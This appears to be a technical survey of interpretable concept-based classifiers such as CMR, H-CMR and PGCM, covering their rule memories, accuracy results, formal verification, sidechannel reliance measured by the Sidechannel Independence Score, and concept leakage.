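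When the rulebook is too small for the digit sums, CMR merges rules. In one experiment with at most nine slots per sum, it learned a single rule for 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. The rule marks the four digit concepts involved as irrelevant and requires all the others to be false. Taken literally, the rule also gives a sum of three for 1 + 0 and 3 + 2. The labels are correct only if the selector does not choose the rule for those pairs.

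The other data sets have no true rules to compare with, so Debot and colleagues read the learned rules and judge them meaningful. Some of them are. In CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with concepts for food, ambience, service and noise, one rule classifies a review as negative if food, ambience and noise are all not good. But the same rulebook contains a rule for positive reviews that requires bad food and service that is not good. A rule for negative reviews has the same conditions plus ambience that is not good, so any review that satisfies it also satisfies the positive rule. A reader of the rulebook cannot tell whether the selector uses the positive rule for the occasional happy customer who disliked the food or to output "no" for reviews that praise the food.

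### Accuracy

Debot and colleagues compared CMR with ordinary bottleneck models that use different task predictors, with DCR, and with a standard neural network without concepts (the black box). They also compared it with the Concept Embedding Model (CEM), which passes an embedding for each concept to a neural task predictor. All the concept-based models received hard concepts.

The measure of accuracy varies by data set. For most, it is subset accuracy, a strict measure that counts an input as correct only if the model answers all of its questions correctly. For CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the model must answer whether the person has wavy hair, has black hair and is male. If errors on these three questions were independent, a subset accuracy of 63% would mean that the model answers each one correctly about 86% of the time.

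For the bird photographs, known as CUB, Debot and colleagues used only the first 10 of the 200 species. Each of these species appears in about 0.5% of the photographs, so a model that always answered "no" when asked whether a photograph shows a given species would be right about 99.5% of the time. They therefore report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability, here in per cent, that a randomly chosen photograph of a species gets a higher score for that species than a randomly chosen photograph of another species. Guessing gives 50%.

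The table gives averages over three runs. MNIST+∗ is MNIST+ without the concepts for the digits 0 and 1.

| Model | MNIST+ | MNIST+∗ | C-MNIST | CelebA | CUB | CEBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, neural predictor | 97.41 | 72.51 | 99.42 | 50.29 | 55.83 | 83.70 |
| Bottleneck, boosted trees | 96.73 | 76.54 | 99.44 | 50.39 | 62.97 | 83.80 |
| CEM | 92.44 | 92.94 | 99.32 | 65.44 | 57.03 | 83.30 |
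| DCR | 90.70 | 92.24 | 98.99 | 35.65 | 50.00 | 67.30 |
| Black box | 83.26 | 83.26 | 99.19 | 65.33 | 64.07 | 88.67 |
| CMR | 97.25 | 94.65 | 99.12 | 63.17 | 60.07 | 85.14 |

CMR is never far behind the best concept-based model, and no other model in the table is as consistent. Its concept predictions are about as accurate as those of the other models, though roughly one percentage point worse on CelebA. Where CMR beats the other concept-based models, its lead is small. On MNIST+∗ it is 1.7 points ahead of CEM, but the standard error is 2.0 for CMR and 1.2 for CEM, so three runs are too few to tell which is better.

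The comparison with the black box is of limited use in judging the rules. The black box did worse on the digit sums, but its accuracy varied widely between runs (mean 83.26, standard error 8.71), and it learned without concept annotations, which help a great deal in adding two digits. On CUB, every model did poorly, including the black box. The models for birds and faces used fixed image embeddings from an existing network, which may have limited them all.

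All these figures come from the team that designed CMR. Colamonaco and colleagues reran the model in 2026 for a comparison with their own.

### Accuracy when concepts are missing

On MNIST+∗, where the concepts no longer contain everything the task needs, accuracy fell from 97.41 to 72.51 for the bottleneck with a neural predictor, but only from 97.25 to 94.65 for CMR.

We can work out how well any model could do from the remaining hard concepts alone. Assume that all 100 pairs of digits are equally common and that the encoder makes no mistakes:

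- In 64 pairs neither digit is 0 or 1, and the concepts determine the sum.
- In 32 pairs exactly one digit is 0 or 1. The concepts leave two possible sums, so the best guess is right for 16 pairs.
- In 4 pairs both digits are 0 or 1. The best guess is a sum of 1, which is right for 2 pairs.

This adds up to a limit of 82%. The best bottleneck model, which used a decision tree, reached 77.63%. CMR scored 94.65%, well above the limit, so some of the information it uses must come from the images through the selector.

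The rulebook confirms this. Only the concept "three" is true for an image pair showing 1 and 3, and the same is true for 0 and 3. Under both the sum 3 and the sum 4, CMR stores a rule that requires a three and no other digit. To answer correctly, the selectors for these sums have to recognise the 0 or 1 from the image, because neither digit has a concept. Whichever sum the model gives, the user sees a satisfied rule that mentions a three but not the 0 or 1 that determined the sum.

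Debot and colleagues extended this test on CelebA by gradually removing concepts. CMR's accuracy stayed high throughout, while that of the bottleneck models dropped sharply. When only "five o'clock shadow" was left, the rulebook for each question consisted of an empty rule, a rule requiring the shadow and a rule requiring its absence. CMR still predicted black hair about as well as before, but the rules were not convincing reasons for the prediction, and Debot and colleagues acknowledge that they are not meaningful in this case. The stable accuracy therefore comes from the selector, and it depends less on the rules as more concepts are removed.

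In a separate experiment on CEBaB, Debot and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict one of the two labels from six concepts. They copied its rules for positive answers into CMR's memory and prevented CMR from learning any of its own. CMR still did better than the tree. Because the rules came from the tree, Debot and colleagues attribute the improvement to the selector. Allowing CMR to learn fifteen further rules raised accuracy again, which suggests that learning the rules and the selector together also helps. When they varied the number of rules for this label, using the full set of concepts, accuracy stayed about the same.

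### Rules that predict concepts

CMR's rules explain the label, but not why the encoder predicted "black throat" for a particular bird. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, a preprint from June 2025, extends the rule memory to explain these concept predictions too. Its model, the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), stores a set of rules for every concept, with five per concept in the bird experiment. One of them predicts "black throat" if the bird has black upperparts, a brown forehead and no yellow throat.

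The rules connect the concepts in a graph. If "yellow throat" occurs in a rule for "black throat", it is a parent of "black throat". Some concepts have only empty rules and therefore no parents. The encoder predicts these source concepts directly from the image, and H-CMR derives the others from them:

1. The encoder produces the source concepts and an embedding of the image.
2. H-CMR rounds the source concepts to true or false.
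3. For a concept whose parents already have values, a selector uses those values and the embedding to assign weights to the concept's rules.
4. H-CMR evaluates the rules on the parents, adds up the results according to the weights and rounds the total.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until every concept has a value.

This works only if the graph has no cycles. If "black throat" and "yellow throat" each depended on the other, H-CMR could not start with either. Training therefore gives each concept a number, and the rule for a concept may use only concepts with higher numbers. All other concepts automatically become irrelevant in that rule. Numbers always decrease from parent to child, so no path can return to its starting point. The restriction does not rule out any graph without cycles, because suitable numbers exist for every such graph.

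H-CMR can treat the label as another concept with its own rules. Designers can also restrict the label to the end of the graph, so that H-CMR predicts the label from the concepts and never concepts from the label.

H-CMR's training objective resembles CMR's. It maximises the probability of the annotated concepts, using the annotated values of their parents, and, as in CMR, a regulariser rewards rules that resemble positive examples. In H-CMR, β is a power on the regulariser, so a larger β favours resemblance, whereas in CMR it favours correct labels. H-CMR's memory is also much bigger, with 62,720 roles to determine for 112 bird concepts, five rules per concept and 112 roles per rule. CMR has 3,360 for three rules on each of ten species.

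The learned rules are often easy to understand but often false as general statements. H-CMR learned that a throat is black if it is not yellow, which is false for birds with white throats. From everyday photographs, it learned that something with a long neck has hooves, which the paper attributes to the horses in the data. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* accepts such rules because only the selected rule has to be right for a given input. As in CMR, the selector must therefore determine when a rule holds, but in H-CMR it does so for each derived concept as well as for the label. A user can see which concepts led to "black throat" but not why the selector chose a rule that ignores white throats.

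Other researchers have modeled relations between concepts without using a memory of rules. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* represents these relations in a latent graph, and *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* arranges concept embeddings in hierarchies.

### What H-CMR gains from its graph

The H-CMR experiments mainly measure concept accuracy, the share of concept values that a model predicts correctly. They use four data sets, covering birds, digit sums, everyday photographs and artificial data, with three runs on each. On all four, H-CMR was about as accurate as a plain neural encoder and two earlier models that also relate concepts to one another, the Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model (SCBM) and the Causal Concept Graph Model (CGM). Storing rules for concepts therefore did not noticeably change concept accuracy. On the digit sums, H-CMR and CGM also kept their label accuracy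 high when the number of concepts fell from twenty to two, while SCBM and a plain bottleneck model did not.

The graph in H-CMR makes concept interventions more useful, because correcting one concept can also change the values of its child concepts and, through them, of concepts further down the graph. In CMR, correcting a concept leaves all the others unchanged.

The artificial data set shows why this helps. It uses images of zeros and ones. Each of its first two concepts is true in 70% of cases if the corresponding digit is a one, and otherwise false, so nobody could predict them reliably from the images. Each of the other five is true, with a little noise, if exactly one of two particular earlier concepts is true. Once a person has supplied the first two values, a model that knows these relations can work out most of the rest.

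H-CMR improved far more after interventions than the plain encoder, and at least as much as SCBM and CGM. Part of any such improvement is automatic, because the concepts that a person sets to their true values count as correct. If a model gets 90% of 112 concepts right and a person sets 50 random ones to their true values, accuracy rises to about 94% even if the other predictions stay the same. The paper therefore also reports the change in accuracy on the concepts that nobody set.

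The order of the corrections also matters. In the main comparison, it followed the graph that H-CMR had learned. One appendix describes this order as running from the source concepts downwards, which lets each correction affect the most other concepts, but another appendix describes the reverse. CGM received the same graph, while SCBM has no graph and gains no advantage from such an order. When the experimenters corrected the most uncertain concepts first, H-CMR did best on every data set except the artificial one. With a random order, SCBM did better than H-CMR on the bird data set.

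## What inspecting the rule memory proves and what the selector hides

CMR's rulebook doesn't show which rule the selector will choose for a given photograph, but some properties of the labels hold whichever rule it chooses. Debot and colleagues propose using formal verification to prove such properties after training, before anyone uses the model.

### Proving a property for every possible choice

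Suppose the rulebook for a label y holds two rules. Rule 1 is "c₁" and rule 2 is "c₁ and not c₂", where c₁ and c₂ are concepts. Debot and colleagues turn this rulebook into one logical formula:

(s₁ ⊕ s₂) ∧ ( y ⇔ (s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) )

Here s₁ is true if the selector chooses rule 1, and s₂ is true if it chooses rule 2. The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of them is true. The second bracket makes y true exactly when the chosen rule holds. The formula contains nothing about how the selector chooses, so a proof has to cover both choices. With two concepts, this gives eight cases:

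| c₁ | c₂ | Label under rule 1 | Label under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | No |
| True | False | Yes | Yes |
| False | True | No | No |
| False | False | No | No |

The table proves "y implies c₁", because every "yes" is in a row where c₁ is true. It does not prove "y implies not c₂", because rule 1 gives "yes" in the first row, where c₂ is true. It also proves "c₁ and not c₂ implies y", because both rules give "yes" in the second row. It does not prove "c₁ implies y", because rule 2 gives "no" in the first row.

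The concepts determine the label in three of the four rows, because the rules agree there. In the first row the rules disagree, so the selector alone determines the label.

The same pattern applies to larger rulebooks. To prove "y implies X", every rule must require X on its own, so a single empty rule prevents any useful proof of this kind. To prove "X implies y", X must be enough to satisfy every rule, so a single impossible rule prevents any useful proof in this direction.

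Debot and colleagues used a simple program that tests the property for every combination of concept values the formula allows. Twelve concepts have only 4,096 combinations. For larger problems, they point to existing verification tools, which accept formulas of this kind.

The formula assumes that one rule produces the label, whereas CMR adds up the contributions of all the rules. The proofs still apply with hard concepts. A total above one half requires at least one satisfied rule, and a total below one half requires at least one failed rule, so the label always matches the output of at least one rule. With soft concepts, a proof can fail. If c₁ has a probability of 0.6 and c₂ has a probability of 0.4, rounding gives "c₁ and not c₂", but rule 2 scores only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A selector that puts all its weight on rule 2 therefore produces a "no" that the proof excluded.

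### Two checks on trained models

For the digit sums, Debot and colleagues proved that CMR never bases a sum on two different digits in the same image. The proof works because every rule requires one digit per image and excludes the other nine. It adds little here because the encoder already prevents two digits from being active in the same image. Its ten digit probabilities add up to one, so at most one can exceed the 50% threshold.

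For faces, Debot and colleagues used a twelve-concept version of CMR and checked that it never assigns wavy hair to a person it predicts is bald. Two of the three rules for wavy hair require "not bald". The third requires all twelve concepts to be true, including "bald", "bangs" and "blond hair". They disregard this rule because nobody is both bald and blond. That is reasonable for people, but the encoder predicts each concept separately, and nothing prevents it from predicting both. The rules therefore prove only that CMR won't assign wavy hair to a person it predicts is bald unless it also predicts the other eleven concepts.

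The same reasoning reveals a mistake in the model's rules for "male". One rule requires all twelve concepts, and the other two require "not bald". With the same exception, the model can therefore never classify a person it considers bald as male. Debot and colleagues do not mention this, but it follows from their published rulebook. This is a good reason to verify the rules, because accuracy figures would hardly reveal such a mistake if the encoder rarely predicted baldness.

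### Predicted concepts and real ones

All these proofs are about concept predictions. If the encoder wrongly predicts that a bald man is not bald, the model may still predict that he has wavy hair, and the proof remains correct. Such errors are common with faces. In Debot and colleagues' main experiment, CMR predicted 86.8% of the facial concept values correctly. Colamonaco and colleagues retrained it on a related collection and measured a balanced accuracy of 76.3%, which is the average of the accuracy on faces that have a concept and the accuracy on faces that lack it.

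Colamonaco and colleagues also object that, with an ordinary encoder, people cannot check what a concept responds to. If the "bald" concept actually responded to a bright forehead, the proof about wavy hair would apply to bright foreheads rather than baldness.

The University of Cambridge lecture slides *Cambridge XAI MPhil L193 2025 Lecture6* (2025) use the fixed program "not C1 or C2" to illustrate the problem. A network has learned the concepts C1 and C2 without supervision, and the program's safety depends on what they mean. If C1 is "pedestrian ahead" and C2 is "brake", the program makes a car brake for pedestrians. If the meanings are swapped, it allows the car to drive on when a pedestrian is ahead.

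### Editing the rules

A readable rulebook also allows rule interventions, in which a person adds a rule or changes a concept's role in an existing one. To change a role, the person blocks the unwanted roles. For example, blocking both "positive" and "negative" makes the concept irrelevant.

An expert can enforce a property, not just check it, by editing the rules. For example, to prevent the model from predicting wavy hair for anyone the encoder considers bald, the expert can make "bald" negative in every rule for wavy hair, including the one that requires all twelve concepts. The selector cannot undo this, because every rule it can choose for wavy hair now requires that the person not be bald. Correcting the error about bald men is harder. The expert can make "bald" irrelevant in the rules for "male", but the selector may need further training before it uses those rules for bald men.

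Debot and colleagues suggest that changing roles could also remove biases and ensure counterfactual fairness, which means that a decision about a person would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Editing the rules alone cannot ensure this. If an expert made "male" irrelevant in every rule of a model that screens job applicants by photograph, the selector would still receive the photograph and could choose stricter rules for women.

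They tested the addition of rules on the digit sums, with at most nine learned rules per sum:

1. They trained CMR for 300 passes through the data.
2. They checked automatically which learned rules differed from the true ones.
3. They added all the missing true rules except one.
4. They trained the model for another 100 passes.

After the researchers added all but one of the true rules to CMR's memory, the learned rules converged to the true ones in every run. For example, CMR had been using one rule for both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. After they added a rule for 1 + 2, the selector began to use it for that sum, and the old rule became the correct one for 3 + 0. CMR had to find the omitted rule by itself, which it did once the added rules covered the other cases.

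Nine slots are enough for every sum except 9, which ten pairs of digits produce. Only four pairs add up to 3, so a lack of space does not explain the merged rule for that sum. Training had apparently settled on a poor solution, and the added rules helped it find a better one. The experiment is weak evidence about human experts because the true rules were known in advance, and an expert editing rules for bird species or job applicants would not have them.

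### Three rules that can produce any label

Debot and colleagues also prove a theorem that weakens the case for reading the rules. It states that CMR is a universal binary classifier, which means that it can match any yes-or-no classification that a neural network without concepts can produce, whatever its concepts are. The theorem requires more than three rules, but the proof needs only these three:

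- an empty rule, which every input satisfies
- a rule that requires every concept to be true
- a rule that requires every concept to be false

The selector answers "yes" by choosing the empty rule. It answers "no" by choosing a rule that the input violates. If at least one concept is false, it chooses the rule that requires every concept to be true. Otherwise, it chooses the rule that requires every concept to be false. The selector can tell these cases apart because it receives the same image as the encoder. Two rules are necessary for "no" because a concept has only one role in each rule, so no rule can contradict itself.

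With this rulebook, the selector can produce any label for any input, so high accuracy is not evidence that the model uses its concepts. Verification also fails, because for every list of concept values, at least one rule accepts it and at least one rejects it. Any link between the concepts and the label therefore depends on which rule the selector chooses.

Debot and colleagues accept that the selector would be a proxy for the label in this case. They address this with the regulariser, but it only discourages trivial rules and does not apply to negative examples.

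The published rulebooks contain trivial rules. For restaurant reviews, both "positive" and "negative" have an empty rule and at least one rule that requires the food to be both good and bad. With these rules, the selector can give either label to any review, so verification can establish almost nothing about this model. In the 37-concept rulebook for faces, one rule for black hair requires blond hair, a goatee, lipstick and a hat, so its only plausible use is to answer "no".

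In the twelve-concept model for faces, one rule for "male" is "not bald and not blond", and another requires all twelve concepts. For anyone who is neither bald nor blond, the selector can choose the first rule to answer "male" or the second to answer "not male", and the concepts play no part in that choice.

The comparison by Colamonaco and colleagues also suggests that the selector contributes much of the accuracy on faces:

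| Model | Concept accuracy (balanced) | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| CMR | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| PGCM | 78.5 | 83.0 |

CMR predicted concepts less accurately than the bottleneck model but predicted labels at least as accurately. Colamonaco and colleagues attribute this to CMR's sidechannel. In PGCM, which has no sidechannel, lower concept accuracy came with slightly lower label accuracy.

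### Two kinds of interpretability

In October 2025, Debot and Marra, who had both worked on CMR, proposed a measure of how much a model relies on its sidechannel. They first distinguish two kinds of interpretability that people often conflate. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can understand how it calculates a label from the concepts and the sidechannel, as with a logic rule or a small decision tree. A prediction is representation interpretable if it uses only information a person can understand, which for these models means only concepts.

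A model's calculation can be easy to follow even if its prediction doesn't depend on the concepts, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a linear formula combines the concepts with one unnamed number from a neural network, and that number already encodes the label. The formula is easy to read, but the concepts play no part in the prediction. If the unnamed number is instead always the same and a neural network combines it with the concepts, the prediction depends only on the concepts, but nobody can follow the calculation.

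By this standard, CMR is functionally interpretable because its rules are readable. Its representation interpretability depends on how much the choice of rule affects the labels.

Debot and Marra describe all sidechannel models with one formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over all values of the concepts c and the sidechannel z. In CMR, z is the number of the chosen slot, and in DCR it is a whole rule. On this view, the sidechannel is uninterpretable even if it has a readable form, because training ties only the concepts to human meanings.

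### The Sidechannel Independence Score

The formula suggests a test. In default mode, the model works as usual. In bottleneck mode, p(z | x) is replaced by a distribution p(z) that does not depend on the input, so the input can affect the label only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same label:

SIS = (1/n) · Σₓ 1[yₓ = ȳₓ]

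Here n is the number of test inputs, yₓ is the label in default mode, and ȳₓ is the label in bottleneck mode. A score of 100% means switching off the sidechannel never changes a label.

There are two ways to switch off CMR's selector. One replaces its weights with their average over the training data, so they are the same for every input. The other applies all the rules at once and answers "yes" if any of them holds. Debot and Marra prefer the second for CMR because the full set of rules can express more than a fixed weighting of them.

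The two versions can give different scores. Take the apple rules "red and not square" and "not red and not square", and suppose that their average weights are 0.6 and 0.4. In default mode, let the selector classify all four of these objects correctly:

| Object | Predicted concepts | Default mode | Average weights | Any rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | Red, not square | Apple | Apple | Apple |
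| Green apple | Not red, not square | Apple | Not apple | Apple |
| Tomato | Red, not square | Not apple | Apple | Apple |
| Square red cushion | Red, square | Not apple | Not apple | Not apple |

With average weights, the modes agree on two of the four objects, so the SIS is 50%. If any rule suffices, they agree on three, and the SIS is 75%. The red apple and the tomato have the same concept values, so no method that uses only the concepts can tell them apart. Default mode distinguishes them because the selector chooses a rule that the tomato violates.

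A test set gives only an estimate of the score on new data. Debot and Marra bound the error of this estimate with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations. For a measured score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, they report a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but their formula gives about 56% to 64%. An interval as narrow as theirs would need about 4,600 inputs. The bound also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the test set.

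Agreement, like accuracy, can be high because "no" is nearly always the right answer. For the digit sums, Debot and Marra therefore count an input as agreement only if the modes agree on every possible sum.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* proposes scores for information that leaks through the concepts, while SIS concerns information that bypasses them. An older measure, the completeness score, estimates how much of the label-relevant information is in the concepts. It can be perfect for a model that ignores its concepts, as long as the sidechannel carries no information that the concepts lack. A strong response to interventions does not rule out reliance on the sidechannel either, because a model can respond strongly to corrected concepts and still get a lot of information from its sidechannel.

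Another idea is to remove all concept information from the sidechannel. Debot and Marra argue that this would damage CMR even when the concepts are sufficient for the task, because the selector would have no useful information left and would choose rules more or less at random.

### Training a model to rely less on its sidechannel

SIS can also guide training. Debot and Marra add a penalty to the training objective, called SIS regularisation, that grows with the difference between the probabilities from the two modes. A higher weight on the penalty makes the model rely more on its concepts but usually lowers its accuracy. The designer can choose how much accuracy to give up by adjusting the weight.

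They tested it on digit sums and on celebrity faces, where the models predicted whether a person was male, young and attractive. All the models used hard concepts. Besides CMR, DCR and CEM, the comparison included the Concept Residual Model (CRM), which passes an embedding and the concepts to a neural task predictor, and the Linear Residual Model (LRM), a version of CRM with a linear task predictor. For each model, they tried three embedding sizes and thirteen penalty weights from 0 to 5, and repeated the experiments with three random starting points.

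Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. Even CRM and CEM scored low on the digit sums, although the concepts contain everything the task needs and a neural task predictor could have learned to add the digits from them. The models used the sidechannel because nothing in their training discouraged it. With the penalty, CRM and CEM reached high accuracy on this task without relying on the sidechannel.

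LRM and DCR predicted the digit sums accurately only when they relied on the sidechannel. In bottleneck mode, they can only express linear relations between the concepts and the label, which isn't enough for the sums. A simpler example is a label that is true if exactly one of two concepts is true. No linear formula over the two concepts can compute it, but a sidechannel can supply the missing combinations, "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first". Using a readable task predictor can therefore make a model rely more on the sidechannel, which isn't readable.

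Debot and Marra also compared the penalty with two existing ways of encouraging CRM to use its concepts. One randomly switches off the sidechannel during training, and the other trains part of the task predictor to give the right label from the concepts alone. Both raised SIS less than the penalty did.

The penalty also made models respond more strongly to concept interventions and made LRM's formula easier to read. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights in its formula for "young" belonged to unnamed numbers from the sidechannel, while with it, the large weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair". The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 84.94% and 84.75%.

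### What the measure shows about CMR

CMR should have an advantage over DCR and LRM on the digit sums. If any satisfied rule is enough for a "yes", a rulebook can express the sum 3 as "0 and 3, or 1 and 2, or 2 and 1, or 3 and 0", which no linear formula can. But CMR did no better than the other two. Like them, it was either accurate or independent of its sidechannel, but not both.

Debot and Marra trace the problem to how CMR learns its rules. They trained decision trees on the true concepts and labels, copied the best tree's rules into CMR's memory and let it learn three more. This version, CMR*, achieved nearly perfect accuracy and SIS on the digit sums. CMR's structure therefore does not force it to depend on the selector, at least when the concepts are complete and good rules are available.

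Debot and Marra tested the original CMR with the weight of its own regulariser set to zero, on the grounds that users would adjust this weight to get rules of the length they prefer. That regulariser is CMR's main defence against trivial rules, so the result shows only how CMR behaves without it.

The 2024 rulebooks, which CMR learned with the regulariser, suggest that the answer depends on the task. For digit sums, they contained exactly the true rules. Applying them all at once gives the correct sum whenever the concepts are correct, so this version should have a high SIS. For restaurant reviews, each label had an empty rule, so bottleneck mode would classify every review as both positive and negative. In the twelve-concept model for faces, it would classify almost everyone as male unless they were bald or blond. Debot and colleagues did not measure SIS for these models, which predate it.

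It is also unclear which bottleneck mode applies to the CMR that Debot and Marra trained without the SIS penalty. They describe CMR as applying all the rules at once, but also say they used the average weights for every model trained without the penalty. The choice can change the score considerably, as the apple example shows.

A score of 100% would mean that the concepts and the rulebook are enough to recompute every label, so the selector would no longer affect the answer. But the selector would still determine which rule the user sees as the explanation. If a red apple on a table satisfies both "red and not square" and "red and table", either rule leads to "apple", and only the selector's network determines which one the model displays.

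## Concepts tied to stored image parts

A "has stripes" concept might respond to tall grass, just as a "bald" concept might respond to a bright forehead. Concept accuracy may not reveal this. If every striped animal in the data stands in grass and no other animal does, a grass detector matches every "has stripes" annotation.

A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced an output, gives some indication of what a concept means to a model in one photograph. Colamonaco and colleagues object that such maps explain only single predictions, so they cannot establish what the concept means to the model in general. Their Prototype-Grounded Concept Model (PGCM) stores pictures with each concept, and people can look through these pictures before the model receives any new input.

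### What concept values contain besides the concept

The wrong evidence is hard to see, but researchers can at least measure how much information a concept's value contains beyond the concept itself. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) did this on five data sets in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They left some known properties out of the concept list, trained the models, and then tried to recover those properties from the scores the encoder passes to the task predictor.

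Their measure is

URR = I(N; Z | C) / H(N)

where N is an omitted property, Z stands for the scores, C for the true concept values, and H(N) for the uncertainty about N before anything is known. To estimate it, they trained one classifier to guess the property from the true concepts and another to guess it from the true concepts and the scores together. The ratio is 0% if the scores add nothing.

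In Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn objects in coloured rooms, the label is the object's shape. The omitted properties include the colours of the floor and walls, and the object's remaining properties are the concepts. For the birds in CUB, the concepts come from twelve groups of attributes, and the other fifteen groups are omitted. The table gives the ratio for omitted properties that Almudévar and colleagues treat as relevant to the label. They also designed the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model (MCBM), which the table shows in its strictest setting.

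| Data set | URR, ordinary network | URR, bottleneck model | URR, MCBM | Label accuracy, bottleneck model | Label accuracy, MCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

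On the three sets of real photographs, the bottleneck model kept about as much of this information as a network without concepts, though there was little to keep for birds and animals. The result is clearest on Shapes3D, where every model predicted all its concepts correctly and the bottleneck model also named every shape correctly. Two variants that pass on only hard concepts named fewer than a third of the shapes correctly, so the concepts themselves contain little information about shape. Nearly all of the bottleneck model's accuracy therefore came from other information in its scores.

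The scores also contained information irrelevant to the label. On Shapes3D, they reduced uncertainty about the object's orientation by 20.6%. Training optimises each score to predict its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information, so Almudévar and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is not a true bottleneck.

MCBM adds the missing penalty, which pulls each concept's score towards 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. A person correcting a concept can then enter the same values. In ordinary bottleneck models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, because overwriting a score also removed other information the task predictor had been using. MCBM responded better to corrections on the everyday and bird photographs, but all the models responded about equally well on the animal photographs.

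The penalty had little effect on the information in everyday photographs, where the ratio fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. It also can't prevent a model from using grass to detect stripes. If grass and stripes always appear together in the data, a grass detector can output exactly 3 for every striped animal and −3 for every other animal. These scores contain no information beyond the annotated concept, but they are still based on the wrong part of the picture.

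Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, also criticise existing models for not showing whether a concept rests on the correct visual evidence. Their model ties each concept to a location in the image. PGCM uses locations too, but it compares what it finds there with a stored collection of examples.

### From image parts to a label

PGCM, which its designers presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, makes a prediction in four steps:

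1. A segmentation network divides the photograph into a fixed number of parts. Each part is a copy of the photograph with everything else blacked out. For faces, the parts are the skin, the hair, the lips and the nose.
2. An encoder turns each part into an embedding and compares it with the embedding of every stored prototype. A softmax turns the similarities into weights.
3. Every prototype has a probability for each concept. The part inherits the weighted average of these probabilities, which PGCM rounds to true or false.
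4. The task predictor computes the label from the rounded concepts of all the parts.

For one part and one concept, the third step is

p(c | part) = Σⱼ wⱼ · πⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of prototype j and πⱼ is the probability that the prototype has the concept.

PGCM has no sidechannel, because the label depends only on the rounded concepts. The choice of a memory entry determines the concepts themselves, whereas in CMR it determines how the concepts lead to a label. But PGCM's step from concepts to label is less readable than CMR's. The task predictor can be a simple linear formula, but in the experiments it was a neural network, so a user who accepts every concept still cannot work out by hand why the face counts as "young".

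Blacking out the rest of the photograph prevents the background from directly affecting the "blond hair" value, if the hair part shows only hair. The background could still affect the value indirectly, because the segmentation network takes the whole photograph as input when it draws the outline. Blacking out the rest also doesn't show which of the remaining pixels mattered. A "pointy nose" value could still depend on the light on the nose instead of its shape.

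### The concept alignment table

Colamonaco and colleagues collect the prototypes in a concept alignment table. Each row shows the picture of one prototype and the concepts active for it. In their model for faces, one row shows a piece of hair with "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair", and another shows skin with "heavy makeup", "no beard" and "pale skin". A person can check whether each listed concept is visible in the picture.

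Read by column, the table defines the concepts. If "red" is active only for prototypes 1 and 2, then

"red" is true ⇔ the part looks like prototype 1 or looks like prototype 2

Colamonaco and colleagues compare this with how logicians define a symbol's meaning by listing the things it refers to. The list learned for "brown hair" included pictures with different hairstyles, which indicates that the style doesn't matter for the colour. The pictures for the digit three differed in colour and position.

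The table applies the definition to a hypothetical model that has stored three objects and knows the concepts "red" and "cube". The last two columns give weights that the model's selector might assign to two new objects.

| Prototype | "Red" | "Cube" | Weights for a red sphere | Weights for a red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a red sphere | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2: a red cylinder | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
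| 3: a blue cube | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

For the sphere, "red" gets 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98 and "cube" gets 0.02. After rounding, the object is red and not a cube, and prototype 1 is a convincing reason for both values.

For the red cube, "red" gets 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 and "cube" gets 0.45, so PGCM again predicts "red" and "not a cube". The prototype with the highest weight, the blue cube, contradicts both values. The weights of the two red prototypes and the blue cube always add up to one, so "red" and "cube" cannot both exceed one half, and the model cannot predict "red cube" for any object with these three prototypes.

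As the example shows, when all the prototypes' probabilities are 0 or 1, a concept is true if the prototypes that have it hold more than half of the total weight. Colamonaco and colleagues put this slightly differently, writing that a concept is true only if some part is similar enough to one of its prototypes, but softmax weights do not require any minimum similarity. If a green cone resembled all three objects equally poorly, each object would get a weight of one third. "Red" would then get 0.67, and the model would describe the cone as red.

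PGCM uses a fixed number of parts, but the pictures of toy objects in the experiments contain varying numbers of objects. PGCM handled this by selecting a black image as the prototype for parts with no object in them.

### How training fills the table

People supply the concept names and their annotations, and training determines the prototypes. PGCM maximises a lower bound on the probability of the training data:

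−Σᵢ KL(q(sᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ p(sᵢ)) + log p(y | c) + Σᵢ E[ log p(cᵢ | sᵢ) + log p(xᵢ | sᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is an image part, cᵢ its annotated concepts, sᵢ the index of the chosen prototype, and q(sᵢ | xᵢ) the weights from the selector. E is the average over prototypes, weighted by q.

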